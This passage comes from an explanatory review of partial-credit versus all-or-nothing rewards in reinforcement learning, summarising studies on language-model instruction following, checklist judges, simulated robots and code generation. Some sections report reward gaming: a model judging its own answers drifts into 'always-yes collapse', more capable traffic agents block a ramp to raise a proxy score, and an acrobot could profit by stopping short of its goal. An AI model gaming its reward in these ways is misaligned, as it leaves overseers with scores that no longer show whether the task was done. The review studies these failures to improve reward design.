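| All-or-nothing | Both | 0.02 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.0196 | 0.0207 |
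| All-or-nothing | One | 0.78 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.0156 | 0.7776 |
| All-or-nothing | Neither | 0.20 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.0040 | 0.2017 |

With partial credit, the preference for the half-right answer rises about six times as fast as the preference for the correct answer, even though the half-right answer's advantage is less than a sixth as large. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the correct answer becomes less likely even though the preference for it has risen. Without partial credit, the correct answer becomes more likely from the first step.

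The decline eventually reverses. As the half-right answer becomes more common, the average reward approaches 0.5, and only the correct answer still has a clear advantage. But by then the correct answer is so rare that each step barely changes the model's preference for it. If its probability has fallen to 0.001, the model needs about 1,000 more steps of this size before it writes the correct answer half the time.

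### How long the delay can be

Shang and colleagues prove that this delay has no upper limit. For any time T, if the correct answer is rare enough at the start, training takes at least T longer when the middling answer gets a middling reward than when it gets the lowest reward. The theorem assumes that the middling answer's reward is above the starting average reward, that the bad answers start with a small but not negligible share of the probability, and that training on one answer doesn't directly affect the others. It also assumes a single prompt and exact averages instead of samples.

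The proved difference in speed is smaller than "arbitrarily long" suggests. If the correct answer's starting probability is π, training takes at most a constant times 1/π without credit for the middling answer, and at least another constant times 1/π^(14/13) with it. Ignoring the constants, these two bounds differ by a factor of only about three when π is one in a million. The delay becomes huge in absolute terms partly because learning is very slow under either reward when the correct answer is that rare. The true slowdown may be larger, because the second bound is only a minimum.

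In simulations, the middling answer started at a probability of 50% and the best answer at 5%, 10% or 15%. The middling answer received a reward of 0.8, the best answer 1, and three bad answers −1. The policy first concentrated on the middling answer and stalled there, and it stalled longer when the best answer started at a lower probability. When the middling answer also received −1, the policy moved directly to the best one. The same happened when the policy learned from sampled answers instead of exact averages.

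Partial credit made the worse of policies A and B score higher. Here, always writing the correct answer is the best policy under both rewards, but the delay still occurs.

Partial credit makes rewards vary more at the start of training, but this extra variation may not last. It disappears once nearly every answer earns the same middling reward. Suppose two constraints are worth 0.5 each, and a model always meets the easy one but meets the hard one only once in 1,000 answers. Even with groups of 96 answers, about 91% of groups would contain only scores of 0.5, and the model would learn nothing from them under group-relative training.

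The update rule also indicates when partial credit is harmless. An incomplete answer generally gains probability only while its reward is above the model's current average, so an answer earning half credit stops gaining once that average exceeds 0.5. If the model practically never writes a particular incomplete answer, its reward hardly matters. Partial credit is most dangerous when incomplete answers are common, complete ones are rare and the average reward is still low.

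### A test with pairs of constraints

Shang and colleagues tested this prediction on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. They added the same two constraints to each of 4,000 ordinary prompts. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint an answer met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. The model trained for 1,000 steps with GRPO, writing 96 answers per prompt.

One pair of constraints required the answer to start with a verb and each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. The model initially met one of these constraints noticeably more often than the other. It learned only the easier one with partial credit, but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. (Experiments that score programs by the tests they pass have found a similar bias towards easy tests.) The other pair required exactly 13 numbers and a new line for every word. The model initially met these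 two constraints at similar rates, and both rewards tended to work well. Two other small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, showed the same contrast with other pairs of constraints.

The all-or-nothing reward was much less reliable than this comparison suggests. When the model rarely met both constraints at the start, it learned both in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest. Even runs with the same random seed could end differently, because computations on graphics processors aren't perfectly repeatable. A designer who needs both constraints and can train several times may still prefer the all-or-nothing reward, because with partial credit the model learns only one. If an answer that meets one constraint is still useful, partial credit is the safer choice.

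The experiment also doesn't show how often partial credit causes this problem. Shang and colleagues tried several pairs of constraints for each model and reported the ones whose behaviour they considered representative. All three models were small, and each task had only two constraints.

### When partial credit helps after all

Unequal starting probabilities don't always slow learning. Shang and colleagues found two further pairs of constraints where Qwen3-1.7B initially met one far more often than the other, yet quickly learned both with partial credit. In one pair, the answer had to use every standard punctuation mark and mention at least seven names from a list. In the other, it had to start with a verb and count from 10 to 50 in multiples of 7. With the all-or-nothing reward, the model also learned both constraints in one of these pairs, but training failed in the other. Training with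 this reward often failed when the model almost never met both constraints at the start.

Their theory offers one explanation. Answers share features, so training a model to write one answer can make similar answers more likely too. With this effect included, the preference for answer y changes at the rate

Σ_z π(z) × (r(z) − V) × similarity(z, y)

where the sum runs over all answers z, including y itself. Take the same three answers, but suppose that the half-right and the correct answer have a similarity of 0.8, on a scale where each answer's similarity to itself is 1. After one step, the correct answer's probability rises from 2% to 2.04% with partial credit and to only 2.02% without it. Partial credit now helps, because reinforcing the half-right answer also reinforces the correct one.

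Shang and colleagues prove that, for some ranges of similarity, giving the half-right answer a middling reward doesn't obstruct training and can be necessary. If that answer instead receives the lowest reward, making it less likely also holds back the correct answer, and the policy's average reward never gets close to the best possible. When similarity is negative, reinforcing the half-right answer makes the correct one less likely. The delay then grows, and from some starting points the average reward never exceeds that of the half-right answer.

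This is consistent with Pu and colleagues' objection that partial credit may reward a route that never leads to success. A program with the right method and a single bug resembles a correct program, so reinforcing it probably helps. A program that prints memorised answers to the visible tests may pass just as many of them, but reinforcing it probably doesn't make the right method more likely. A designer therefore can't judge the effect of partial credit from the fraction of tests passed alone.

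If full success is as rare as one in 1,024 attempts, partial credit can still be worth the risk that learning will stall later. Experiments with programming problems have tested one possible compromise, switching from partial to full credit during training.

### Checklists marked by a fallible model

The rewards so far have been exact, because a program can check whether an answer starts with a verb. Many other instructions need a language model as a judge, and judges make mistakes. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using a judge. In the first, the judge decides once whether an answer does everything the prompt asks, and the reward is 1 or 0. In the second, the judge answers a checklist of K yes-or-no questions, and the reward is the fraction of "yes" verdicts.

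For example, if a prompt asks for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", the checklist has three items: the number of points, their subject and the forbidden word.

Averaging several independent yes-or-no judgments reduces noise. A judgment that is right 80% of the time has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, while the average of eight such judgments has a variance of 0.16 / 8 = 0.02. In general, the variance is at most 1/4 for one judgment and 1/(4K) for the average of K judgments.

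Judgments of the same answer are rarely independent, though, because a judge that misunderstands the answer may get several items wrong at once. If every pair of the eight judgments has a correlation of 0.3, the variance of their average is about 0.062, so averaging reduces the variance of a single judgment by a factor of 2.6 instead of 8.

Averaging can't remove the bias that partial credit introduces. If only complete answers count, an answer that meets seven of eight requirements should earn 0, but a perfect judge with a checklist would give it 0.875.

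### When a checklist gives the better update

To weigh the noise against the bias, Dash and colleagues define an ideal update. This is the change that training would make if the reward were 1 for answers that meet every requirement and 0 for all others, without any mistakes. They then ask whether the checklist or the single judgment gives an update closer to the ideal, measured by the average squared distance. The result depends on five quantities besides K:

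- p is the probability that the single judgment approves a complete answer.
- q is the probability that the single judgment rejects an incomplete answer.
- p′ is the probability that the judge approves a checklist item that the answer meets.
- q′ is the probability that the judge rejects a checklist item that the answer doesn't meet.
- Δ is the share of items that an incomplete answer meets.

If the K judgments are independent, the checklist's update is at least as close to the ideal for a complete answer whenever

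p′ ≥ p

In words, the judge must be at least as good at recognising that an item is met as at recognising that the whole answer is complete. For an incomplete answer, the checklist's update is at least as close whenever

(1 − q′ + (p′ + q′ − 1)Δ)² + 1/(4K) ≤ 1 − q

The expression in the large brackets is the answer's average checklist score. The ideal reward is 0, so the square of this average is the error from bias. Noise adds at most 1/(4K). On the right, 1 − q is the probability that the single judgment wrongly approves the answer. The condition therefore requires the checklist's total error from bias and noise to be no larger than the single judgment's error.

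Dash and colleagues estimated these probabilities for two judges, the open-weight models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. For the smaller one, p was 0.477, q was 0.662, p′ was 0.873 and q′ was 0.717. Putting these values into the condition for an incomplete answer, with a checklist of eight items, gives:

| Items met out of eight | Average checklist score | Bias squared plus 1/(4K) | At most 1 − q = 0.338? |
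|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.11 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.22 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.37 | No |
| 7 | 0.80 | 0.67 | No |

The checklist gives the better update for answers that fail most items, but the worse one for nearly complete answers. For an answer that meets seven of eight items, the squared bias alone is 0.64, so at these error rates a longer checklist wouldn't help if the share of items met stayed the same. A partly trained model is also likely to write nearly complete answers often, and Shang and colleagues' theory predicts a stall at that stage.

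The theorem compares noise with bias, but it doesn't measure learning speed. Its criterion counts any difference in reward between two incomplete answers as an error, even though a model that has never succeeded can learn only from such differences. The conditions are therefore informative when complete answers are fairly common and the judge is noisy, but they can't show whether partial credit is worth having when success is rare.

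Dash and colleagues also report that the bias was small enough in 81.5% of the answers they sampled. They used a simpler condition that ignores noise and requires (p′ + q′ − 1)Δ to be at most q′ − q for incomplete answers. With the estimates for GPT-OSS-20B, an incomplete answer satisfies this only if it meets fewer than a tenth of its constraints. The 81.5% must therefore consist almost entirely of answers that met all or none of their constraints, for which partial credit makes no difference.

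### What the checklists achieved in training

The training experiments used Command R7B, Cohere's seven-billion-parameter model, and about 56,000 prompts with explicit constraints. DeepSeek-R1 generated the checklists in advance, mostly with five to eight items each. Dash and colleagues measured performance on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check, so the final scores didn't depend on a fallible judge.

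The model scored 73.89% before this training. The table gives its scores after 500 steps:

| Judge | One judgment of the whole answer | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.80% | 84.20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.58% | 85.00% |

The best checklist run gained 11.1 points. An exact rule-based reward, which Dash and colleagues included as a reference, reached 88.92%.

Most of this gain can't be due to partial credit, because a single yes-or-no judgment by the larger judge gained 11.7 points. The checklist was clearly ahead only with the smaller judge, by 3.4 points. This fits the theory's prediction that a checklist helps most when judgments of the whole answer are noisy. However, the checklist both asks easier questions and rewards incomplete answers. Giving a reward of 1 only when the judge approves every item would have separated the two effects, but Dash and colleagues don't report such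 a run.

The quality of the checklist mattered a great deal. These scores are from shorter runs of 200 steps:

| Source of the checklist | GPT-OSS-20B as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B before training | 75.07% | 80.97% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.41% | 84.00% |
| The prompt's true constraints | 85.90% | 86.58% |

With the smaller judge, replacing the weakest checklists with the true constraints added almost 11 points. Switching to the larger judge added at most six. A poor checklist may leave out a requirement, combine two in one question, or add one that isn't in the prompt, such as that the response be engaging. The judge can then answer every question correctly and still produce a misleading reward.

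### When the model marks its own work

A separate judge takes extra computing time, and there may be none available that is better than the model being trained. Dash and colleagues therefore also let the model judge its own answers, using the same parameters to write and to judge. Without safeguards, the model's IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps.

When the same parameters are used to write answers and to judge them, training can raise the measured reward either by improving the answers or by making the judge more lenient. Dash and colleagues call the extreme result "always-yes collapse", in which the judge approves almost every item for almost every answer. All answers in a group then receive nearly the same reward, so the model has nothing left to learn from.

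When the original Command R7B judged the answers with its parameters fixed, the model in training scored 73.83% after 200 steps, almost the same as at the start. Training with a weak judge therefore didn't improve the model, but the large drop occurred only when training could also change the judge. This kind of failure doesn't require partial credit, since a model that gives itself a single yes-or-no verdict could become lenient in the same way.

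Dash and colleagues added several safeguards. The model also trained as a judge on examples with known correct verdicts, and later on its own recent answers if repeated judgments of them mostly agreed. A penalty discouraged "yes" verdicts on answers that had failed the checklist as a whole, and the reward used several votes per item instead of one. After 100 steps, the scores were:

| Safeguards | IFEval score |
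|---|---|
| Known examples, three votes, strong penalty | 74.77% |
| Known examples, three votes, weaker penalty | 75.56% |
| The same with recent answers added | 76.27% |
| The same with eight votes | 77.02% |

The best version gained about three points over the starting model, far less than the runs with a separate, stronger judge. The runs with safeguards were only a quarter as long as the one that collapsed, so they don't show whether the safeguards would keep working for 400 steps.

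## Experiments with games and simulated robots

A simulator can check a completion condition exactly and repeat a training run many times, so games and simulated robots are good places to change the reward while keeping everything else the same. In practice, other things often change along with the reward, and the results don't favour one kind of reward in every task. Rewards for getting closer to a goal sped up learning in one task and prevented it in others.

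### A head start that disappears

Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to align crystals, a chore that physicists usually do by hand before scattering experiments. The agent sees the pattern of spots that X-rays make when they bounce off the crystal. It then turns the crystal by up to 10° around each of two axes, and it succeeds when a chosen direction in the crystal is within 5° of the beam. The dense reward at step t was

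100 × (dₜ₋₁ − dₜ)/(d₀ × √t)

where dₜ is the remaining angle and d₀ the starting angle. Reaching the target within 50 steps earned another 100. The sparse alternative gave −1 per step and the same 100 for success.

Oppliger and colleagues ran this comparison on a simulated cubic crystal, with five training runs. Agents learned faster with the dense reward, but those with the sparse reward performed equally well by the end.

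The cubic crystal is a favourable case for sparse reward because its three main axes are equivalent and the agent can align any of them. About 1% of all orientations are within 5° of one of these axes, so an untrained agent that turns the crystal at random has a fair chance of success. The other two crystal types in the study have only one suitable axis, which makes success by luck about a third as likely. Oppliger and colleagues don't report the comparison for those types.

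The dense reward also has a small flaw of the kind the theory of loops predicts. Because of the √t, an agent gains more by turning towards the target early than it loses by turning away later. An agent that starts 50° away and swings back and forth by 10° collects a reward of about 11 in 50 steps. The reward of 100 for finishing is far larger, so the flaw does no harm here.

### Distance rewards that taught nothing

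*Hindsight Experience Replay*, by Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), reports a well-known failure of distance rewards. A simulated robot arm had to push a box to a target, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, or pick up a box and move it. The sparse reward was −1 at every step when the object was away from its target and 0 when it was there. The dense rewards used the object's distance from the target, the square of that distance, or the change in either from one step to the next. No agent learned any of the tasks with any of the dense rewards.

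Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, reducing the distance at every step is not the same goal as having the object on target at the end. Second, a distance reward penalises every push in the wrong direction, so an agent that can't yet push accurately may learn not to touch the object at all.

The crystal task largely avoids both problems. Its reward kept a large bonus for success, and every turn of the crystal changes the angle, so the agent quickly gets feedback on which turns help, whereas the robot arm has to reach the object before its actions affect the distance. Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried only simple distance formulas, and note that other researchers had succeeded at similar tasks with more elaborate rewards.

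The sparse reward didn't work by itself either. It worked only in combination with *hindsight relabelling*, which gets information from failed attempts without giving them partial credit. Suppose the robot's policy takes a goal as part of its input, such as "dish at the left end of the shelf", and the dish ends up at the right end:

1. The software stores the attempt as a failure at its original goal.
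2. It stores a copy in which the goal is "dish at the right end of the shelf".
3. It recalculates the rewards in the copy with the same true-or-false predicate, which now reports a success.
4. The agent learns from both versions.

The agent gradually learns to put a dish wherever the goal specifies, including the left end. The designer doesn't have to choose a distance measure or weights, and an attempt still earns the success reward only if it meets the stated goal.

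In one toy problem, the agent sees a row of switches and must match a target pattern by flipping one switch at a time. With 40 switches there are about a trillion patterns, so random flipping practically never succeeds. A standard deep Q-learning agent could solve the problem with at most 13 switches, but with relabelling it solved it with 50.

Relabelling requires a learning algorithm that can use stored steps from attempts at other goals, as Q-learning can. The agent must also achieve something worth relabelling. If the robot never touches the dish, every relabelled copy has the goal "dish where it started", which was already met before the attempt began.

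### Relabelling with predicates

The software also has to select which parts of the outcome count as the new goal. Current benchmarks often use the complete later state. A robot that has moved a cube then counts as successful only if it also matches the recorded joint angles, gripper position and velocities. A simple task ends up with many required conditions, most of them irrelevant.

Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, let the goal be a predicate instead. Each relabelled goal has a list of ones and zeros marking which quantities count. An attempt succeeds if the average squared difference over the marked quantities is small enough. The software varies the list during training, so one outcome provides examples for many predicates. In the dish task, an attempt that ends with dishes 1 and 3 on the shelf would fail the full task but fully satisfy "dishes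 1 and 3 on the shelf".

The experiments used five learning algorithms on recorded robot data, with five training runs each. On the tasks with cubes and other objects, the method raised the average success rate from 24.5% with complete states to 55.0%. Agents that knew in advance which quantities mattered reached 60.6%. In simple mazes, where the state contains little besides the position, the three methods performed almost equally well.

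The method did worse in a maze with a four-legged robot. One algorithm's success rate fell from 82% to 54%, and another's from 61% to 30%. Vélez García and colleagues warn that training on many predicates at once can cause interference and that the agent may not learn predicates with few examples in the data. They didn't include a graded reward in the comparison, so their results show the value of choosing the right predicate but don't establish whether relabelling is better than partial credit.

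### Learning from temporal-logic rewards

A more careful dense reward might avoid the problems of using a simple distance. Li and colleagues tested this with robustness, their score for the margin by which an attempt satisfies a temporal-logic formula. A simulated arm with three joints had two tasks, both with obstacles: reaching a goal and staying there, and visiting three goals in a fixed order without returning to any. They compared robustness with a discrete reward, which assigned fixed amounts for reaching goals and hitting obstacles, and with a weighted sum of distances, whose weights they chose by a systematic search. They trained each version four times.

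On the simpler task, the weighted sum did about as well as robustness. On the three-goal task, robustness was clearly better, and the arm learned nothing useful from the discrete reward. However, Li and colleagues scored all agents by robustness, which favors the agents trained on it. They defend this choice by arguing that any score above zero guarantees that the attempt satisfied the formula. The weighted sum was also a weak baseline on the three-goal task, since it rewarded the arm for staying away from goals it had to visit later.

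The test on a physical robot counts successes, which avoids the problem of scale. A Baxter robot had to put a slice of bread in a toaster. The formula required the robot to reach the slot, never hit the table or toaster, and keep its gripper closed until it reached the slot and open afterwards. The alternative was again a weighted sum, combining the distance to the slot, the distance from the toaster and the gripper's error. Li and colleagues tuned its weights by hand because a full search would have taken too long on a real robot.

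After 80 rounds of ten attempts, the policy trained on robustness succeeded in all ten test trials. The other policy failed because it never learned when to open the gripper. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the minimum in the robustness formula, which keeps the agent working on the condition it is furthest from meeting. In a weighted sum, a large weight on distance can hide the gripper's effect on the score.

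This advantage depends on scaling the conditions to comparable ranges, which Li and colleagues did by hand. The ten trials tested one trained policy for each reward, so they show that the successful policy was reliable, but not how often training would produce one. Because both rewards were dense, the experiment supports one way of combining conditions over the other, not dense reward in general.

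### Graded against true-or-false formulas

Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) compared graded formulas directly with true-or-false ones in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*. Robustness is available only at the end of an attempt, so they built monitors that track the highest or lowest grade so far. At every step, the agent receives the formula's current grade times a weight. If the agent violates a safety condition, it receives a fixed penalty for the rest of the episode.

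Adalat and Belardinelli tested the monitors in 12 standard environments, with ten runs in each of the six continuous ones and 500 in each of the six grid worlds. They measured success by a task-completion score between 0 and 100%, which the agents never saw, and averaged it over all of training. Agents trained with the graded monitor scored higher than those trained with the true-or-false one in 11 of the 12 environments, but the reward that came with the environment, sometimes adjusted, produced the highest score of the three in nine.

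The descriptions of the environments show that the two monitors often differed in more than the grading:

| Environment | Difference apart from grading | True-or-false | Graded | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | None | 45.0% | 72.1% | 74.4% |
| Two-legged walker | None | 7.4% | 14.4% | 16.8% |
| Pole on a cart | None | 30.9% | 33.3% | 44.7% |
| Acrobot (two-link pendulum) | Five times the weight on the goal, extra reward for speed | 4.8% | 94.8% | 99.1% |
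| Car on a hill | Extra reward for speed | 37.0% | 42.3% | 39.8% |
| Frozen lake | None, and no condition is graded | 62.2% | 59.0% | 58.9% |

On the frozen lake, both monitors had the same formulas, weights and true-or-false conditions, yet their scores differed by 3.2 points. The implementations must therefore differ in some other way, which could also explain the gain of 2.4 points for the pole on a cart.

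The gain is much larger for the pendulum, but its true-or-false condition was almost impossible to satisfy. The pendulum counted as upright only if the cosine of its angle was exactly 1, which practically never happens in a continuous simulation. Allowing a tolerance of a few degrees would have made the comparison fairer.

The completion score also gives partial credit. For the pendulum, it averages the same two grades that the graded monitor uses. This matters most for the acrobot, which must swing its tip up to a target height. Once the tip has reached nine-tenths of that height, the graded reward for the goal is 45 at every later step, while reaching the target gives 50 once and ends the episode. In theory, the agent would collect more reward by stopping just short, as the dish robot would with four dishes on the shelf. An average completion of 94.8% doesn't show whether the agents usually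 finished.

### Posture rewards for a running robot

If the danger lies in rewarding a score at every step, rewarding changes in the score should be safer. Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested this in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, using a simulated humanoid robot that had to run at a commanded speed and turning rate. The basic reward was for following the commands, moving smoothly and using little effort. Two other versions added rewards for an upright torso, a body height of 0.6 m and well-aligned legs. The direct version rewarded good posture at every step, while the potential-based version used the same posture scores as potentials, rewarding changes in them.

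They trained each version ten times and compared the agents on the basic reward alone. The potential-based version finished slightly higher and learned slightly faster, but the larger difference was in consistency. The variance between runs was 0.95 with potentials, 1.91 with direct rewards and 2.03 with neither. The basic version learned to run with its legs turned inwards and often fell in fast turns, and posture rewards of either kind corrected this.

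The robot ran at an average height of 0.596 m with direct rewards, almost exactly the value the designers had picked by hand, and at 0.639 m with potentials. The potentials seem to have guided the robot towards a sensible posture without forcing it to match an arbitrary height.

Jeon and colleagues then varied each posture reward from a tenth to ten times its normal size. Large direct rewards made the robot neglect running in favour of posture. The reward for an upright torso interfered with running the most, since a running body naturally leans and sways. The potential-based rewards worked over a much wider range of sizes, so a designer would need less trial and error to set them.

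The potential-based version didn't exactly meet the conditions of the shaping theorem, because Jeon and colleagues left γ out of the shaping reward to keep training stable. The robot therefore still received a reward for good posture at every step, though by their published weights it was only 1/500 of the direct reward for an upright torso. This means the experiment compares a strong incentive to hold a posture with a very weak one, which may explain much of the difference.

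### Separating the tests from the guidance

Jeon and colleagues kept the task reward separate from the posture rewards but still added them together. Yu, Wu and Ke, in *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, separate defining the goal from guiding learning more completely. The designer writes *pass-fail tests*, which define the goal, and *indicative tests*, which return numbers that guide learning. For a simulated two-legged walker that has to run, the pass-fail tests set thresholds for the torso's angle and height and for running speed, and the indicative tests measure the same three quantities.

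The designer sets no weights. The software instead compares pairs of attempts by a list of rules, moving to the next only if there is a tie:

1. If both attempts pass every pass-fail test, they are equally good.
2. The attempt that passes more of these tests is better.
3. The attempt that passes the test with the lowest past pass rate is better.
4. The attempt with the higher result on an indicative test is better, starting with the quantity that training has improved least.

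A neural network learns to give the better attempt in each pair a higher return, and a second network divides that return among the steps. The agent then trains on these learned rewards.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on a standard set of simulated robots, with ten runs per task. It matched or beat the hand-written rewards when used with the learning algorithm it was designed for, although it started more slowly because it had to learn the reward first. It fell well short on some tasks when used with PPO.

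Hand-set weights can go wrong, as they did for the walker. Its standard reward multiplies a posture score by a speed score, and height counts three times as much as uprightness in the posture score. The agent trained on this reward ran fast and upright but too low. With a height grade of 0.8 and perfect grades on everything else, it would still receive 85% of the maximum reward. The test-driven agent ran equally fast and met the height and angle requirements better, although its movements were less steady.

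This method still gives partial credit, since an attempt that passes two tests ranks above one that passes one. An attempt that passes every test always ranks first, but the ranking doesn't determine how much higher its return is, so a policy that never finishes the task could still have a higher average return than one that often does. Yu and colleagues prove that training on a suitable return moves the policy closer to the set that passes every test. Their proof assumes that the return never ranks a more distant attempt above a closer one, but the four rules only approximate that distance.

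### When a more capable agent does worse

A reward that works in one experiment may fail when a stronger agent trains on it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* with nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulations: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Some proxies gave one part of the goal the wrong weight, some replaced the goal with a related quantity, and some measured the goal in too small an area. They then made the agents more capable by giving them larger networks, longer training, finer control or more accurate observations.

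More capable agents often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward, and in some cases the change was abrupt. One proxy was the average speed of traffic, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation. Agents with small networks learned to let cars merge smoothly onto the motorway, but agents with networks above a certain size blocked the ramp instead.

Pan and colleagues chose the flaws deliberately, and not every proxy failed this way, so the results don't show how often an ordinary partial-credit reward would fail. But they do show that a successful test with a small agent is weak evidence about a larger one. Because the change can be sudden, designers can't count on a gradual decline as a warning. They need to recheck the success rate whenever the agent becomes more capable, even if the reward stays the same.

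### What simulations cannot show

Simulated attempts can be run very quickly and in large numbers. Adalat and Belardinelli could run a million episodes per reward in each grid world, and each of Jeon and colleagues' training runs covered about 11 days of simulated running in half an hour. The Baxter robot learned from 800 attempts of about six seconds each. A finding that sparse reward eventually catches up, as with the crystals, is therefore of limited use when a robot can't make enough attempts to reach that point. For a physical robot, the head start from partial credit may determine whether it learns the task at all.

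Simulators also provide a signal when the task is done. Oppliger and colleagues' agent worked on real crystals after training only in simulation, and needed only one or two more steps on average. But the real instrument has no built-in signal for correct alignment, so they trained a separate network to recognise it, and that network occasionally made mistakes. They tested transfer only for agents trained with the dense reward, so it is unknown whether agents trained with the sparse reward would transfer as well.

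Failure does no damage in simulation either. Li and colleagues let the simulated arm pass through obstacles during training, though this lowered its reward, because it helped the arm learn. For the Baxter robot, they had to remove the toaster and treat its place as a forbidden region. A robot can't learn as freely from collisions when it trains among objects it can break.

Pan and colleagues could measure the harm from a flawed proxy because they had written the true reward. Outside a simulation, the designer may have only the proxy. In the traffic example, the proxy score would have kept rising while the cars waited on the ramp, so it would not have revealed the problem.

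## Experiments that score a language model's finished work

A computer can run a program against a hundred tests in seconds, so a program written by a language model is almost as easy to score as a simulated robot. The share of tests the program passes is an obvious form of partial credit and gives the model more to learn from. But in the most direct comparisons, models trained on this score solved no more problems than models trained with an all-or-nothing reward.

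### More informative groups, no more solved problems

In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, on 7,436 programming problems with an average of 104 tests each. In the main experiments, the model could submit up to four programs each time it tried a problem, and it saw the test results after each program. It tried each problem ten times, and training compared the rewards from those ten tries.

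With the all-or-nothing reward, the model learned nothing from between 60% and 70% of groups because all ten rewards in each group were equal. Rewarding the share of tests passed made such groups much rarer. But the model trained with that reward solved 29.4% of a set of problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, while the model trained with the all-or-nothing reward solved 31.6%. On four other test sets, the two models scored within 1.5 points of each other, and each was ahead on two.

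### How easy tests dominate the score

Wang and colleagues blame the mix of tests. Let pᵢⱼ be 1 if program i passes test j and 0 if it fails, and let wⱼ be the weight of test j. The program's score is

rᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ pᵢⱼ

If there are ten tests and every weight is 1/10, this is the share of tests passed. Averaging over the N programs in a group and changing the order of the sums gives

average = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ wⱼ pᵢⱼ = Σⱼ wⱼ ρⱼ

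where ρⱼ is the share of programs that pass test j. The group's average is therefore the weighted sum of the tests' pass rates, and easy tests contribute most of it if there are many of them. There usually are. The training problems came from a collection called TACO, and for 53% of its problems, more than 90% of the tests were already easy before training, meaning that over 80% of the model's programs passed them. The figures for two other collections were 57% and 58%.

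Suppose a problem has ten equally weighted tests. Nine in ten programs pass each of the eight easy tests, and one in ten passes each of the two hard ones. The average score is (8 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1)/10 = 0.74, of which the easy tests supply 0.72. Now compare two programs:

| Program | Easy tests passed | Hard tests passed | Score | Score minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 0.8 | +0.06 |
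| B | 6 | 1 | 0.7 | −0.04 |

Training makes programs like A more likely and programs like B less likely, even though B handles a case that nine in ten programs get wrong.

A test that every program passes raises the average score but has no effect on the advantages, because it adds the same amount to every program's score. Easy tests distort training only to the extent that some programs fail them. In this example, they account for 80% of the variance in scores if programs pass or fail each test independently. They account for 94% if each program passes either all or none of the easy tests, and either both or neither of the hard ones.

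### Reweighting the tests

Wang and colleagues' method, VeRPO, gives a test less weight if many programs pass it, and also if many other tests have a similar pass rate:

wⱼ = e^(−2ρⱼ) / (number of tests with a pass rate close to ρⱼ)

The method counts similar tests with a smooth function rather than a sharp cut-off. In the ten-test example, an easy test now has a weight of 0.165/8, or about 0.021, and a hard test 0.819/2, or about 0.409. Program A scores 0.165 and program B scores 0.533, while the group's average is 0.231, so training now favours B.

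Dividing by the number of similar tests matters most when easy tests are very numerous. Wang and colleagues give an example with 100 tests that 95% of programs pass and ten that 20% pass. One program passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, while another passes 50 easy tests and five hard ones:

| Weights | 90 easy, 0 hard | 50 easy, 5 hard |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Lower for easy tests | 13.5 | 10.8 |
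| Lower for easy tests, divided by the number of similar tests | 0.13 | 0.41 |

The rows use different scales, so only the order within each row matters. The second program may not deserve the higher score, since it fails half of the tests that almost every other program passes. VeRPO assumes that passing a rarely passed test brings the model closer to a complete solution, which is plausible but won't be true of every problem.

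The method also adds a separate reward for full success. If the last program passes every test, the model earns 0.95ⁿ, where n is the number of programs it submitted, so quick solutions earn slightly more. Training works out one advantage from this reward and another from the weighted tests, and adds the two together. The table gives the share of Codeforces problems solved with different combinations:

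| Partial credit | Without the full-success reward | With the full-success reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.7% |
| Share of tests passed | 29.4% | 35.8% |
| Lower weights for easy tests | 35.2% | 35.1% |
| VeRPO's weights | 37.6% | 40.4% |

The complete method scored 8.83 points higher than standard all-or-nothing training, which reached 31.6%. This was its largest gain on any benchmark, and its average gain over six benchmarks was 3.12 points. When the model could submit only one program per problem, in both training and testing, the average gain was 1.26 points.

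Partial credit explains only part of the 8.83-point gain. Without it, VeRPO still scored 3.1 points higher than standard training. That version differs from standard training in that it favours quick solutions and doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. Adding credit for the plain share of tests passed raised the score by another 1.1 points, while using the reweighted tests instead raised it by 5.8.

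A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, also improved, by 3.5 points on average. Wang and colleagues give one score for each version and don't report how much scores vary between training runs, so a difference of a point or two could easily be due to chance, though the gain on Codeforces is less likely to be.

### The same comparison with other models

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared the share of tests with the all-or-nothing reward using three models and two algorithms. One algorithm was GRPO. The other, RLOO, compares each program with the average of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. All other settings were the same, including 16 programs per problem. The table gives the percentage of 403 new problems that each model solved with one program, and with at least one of 16:

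| Model and algorithm | One program: all-or-nothing | One program: share of tests | 16 programs: all-or-nothing | 16 programs: share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
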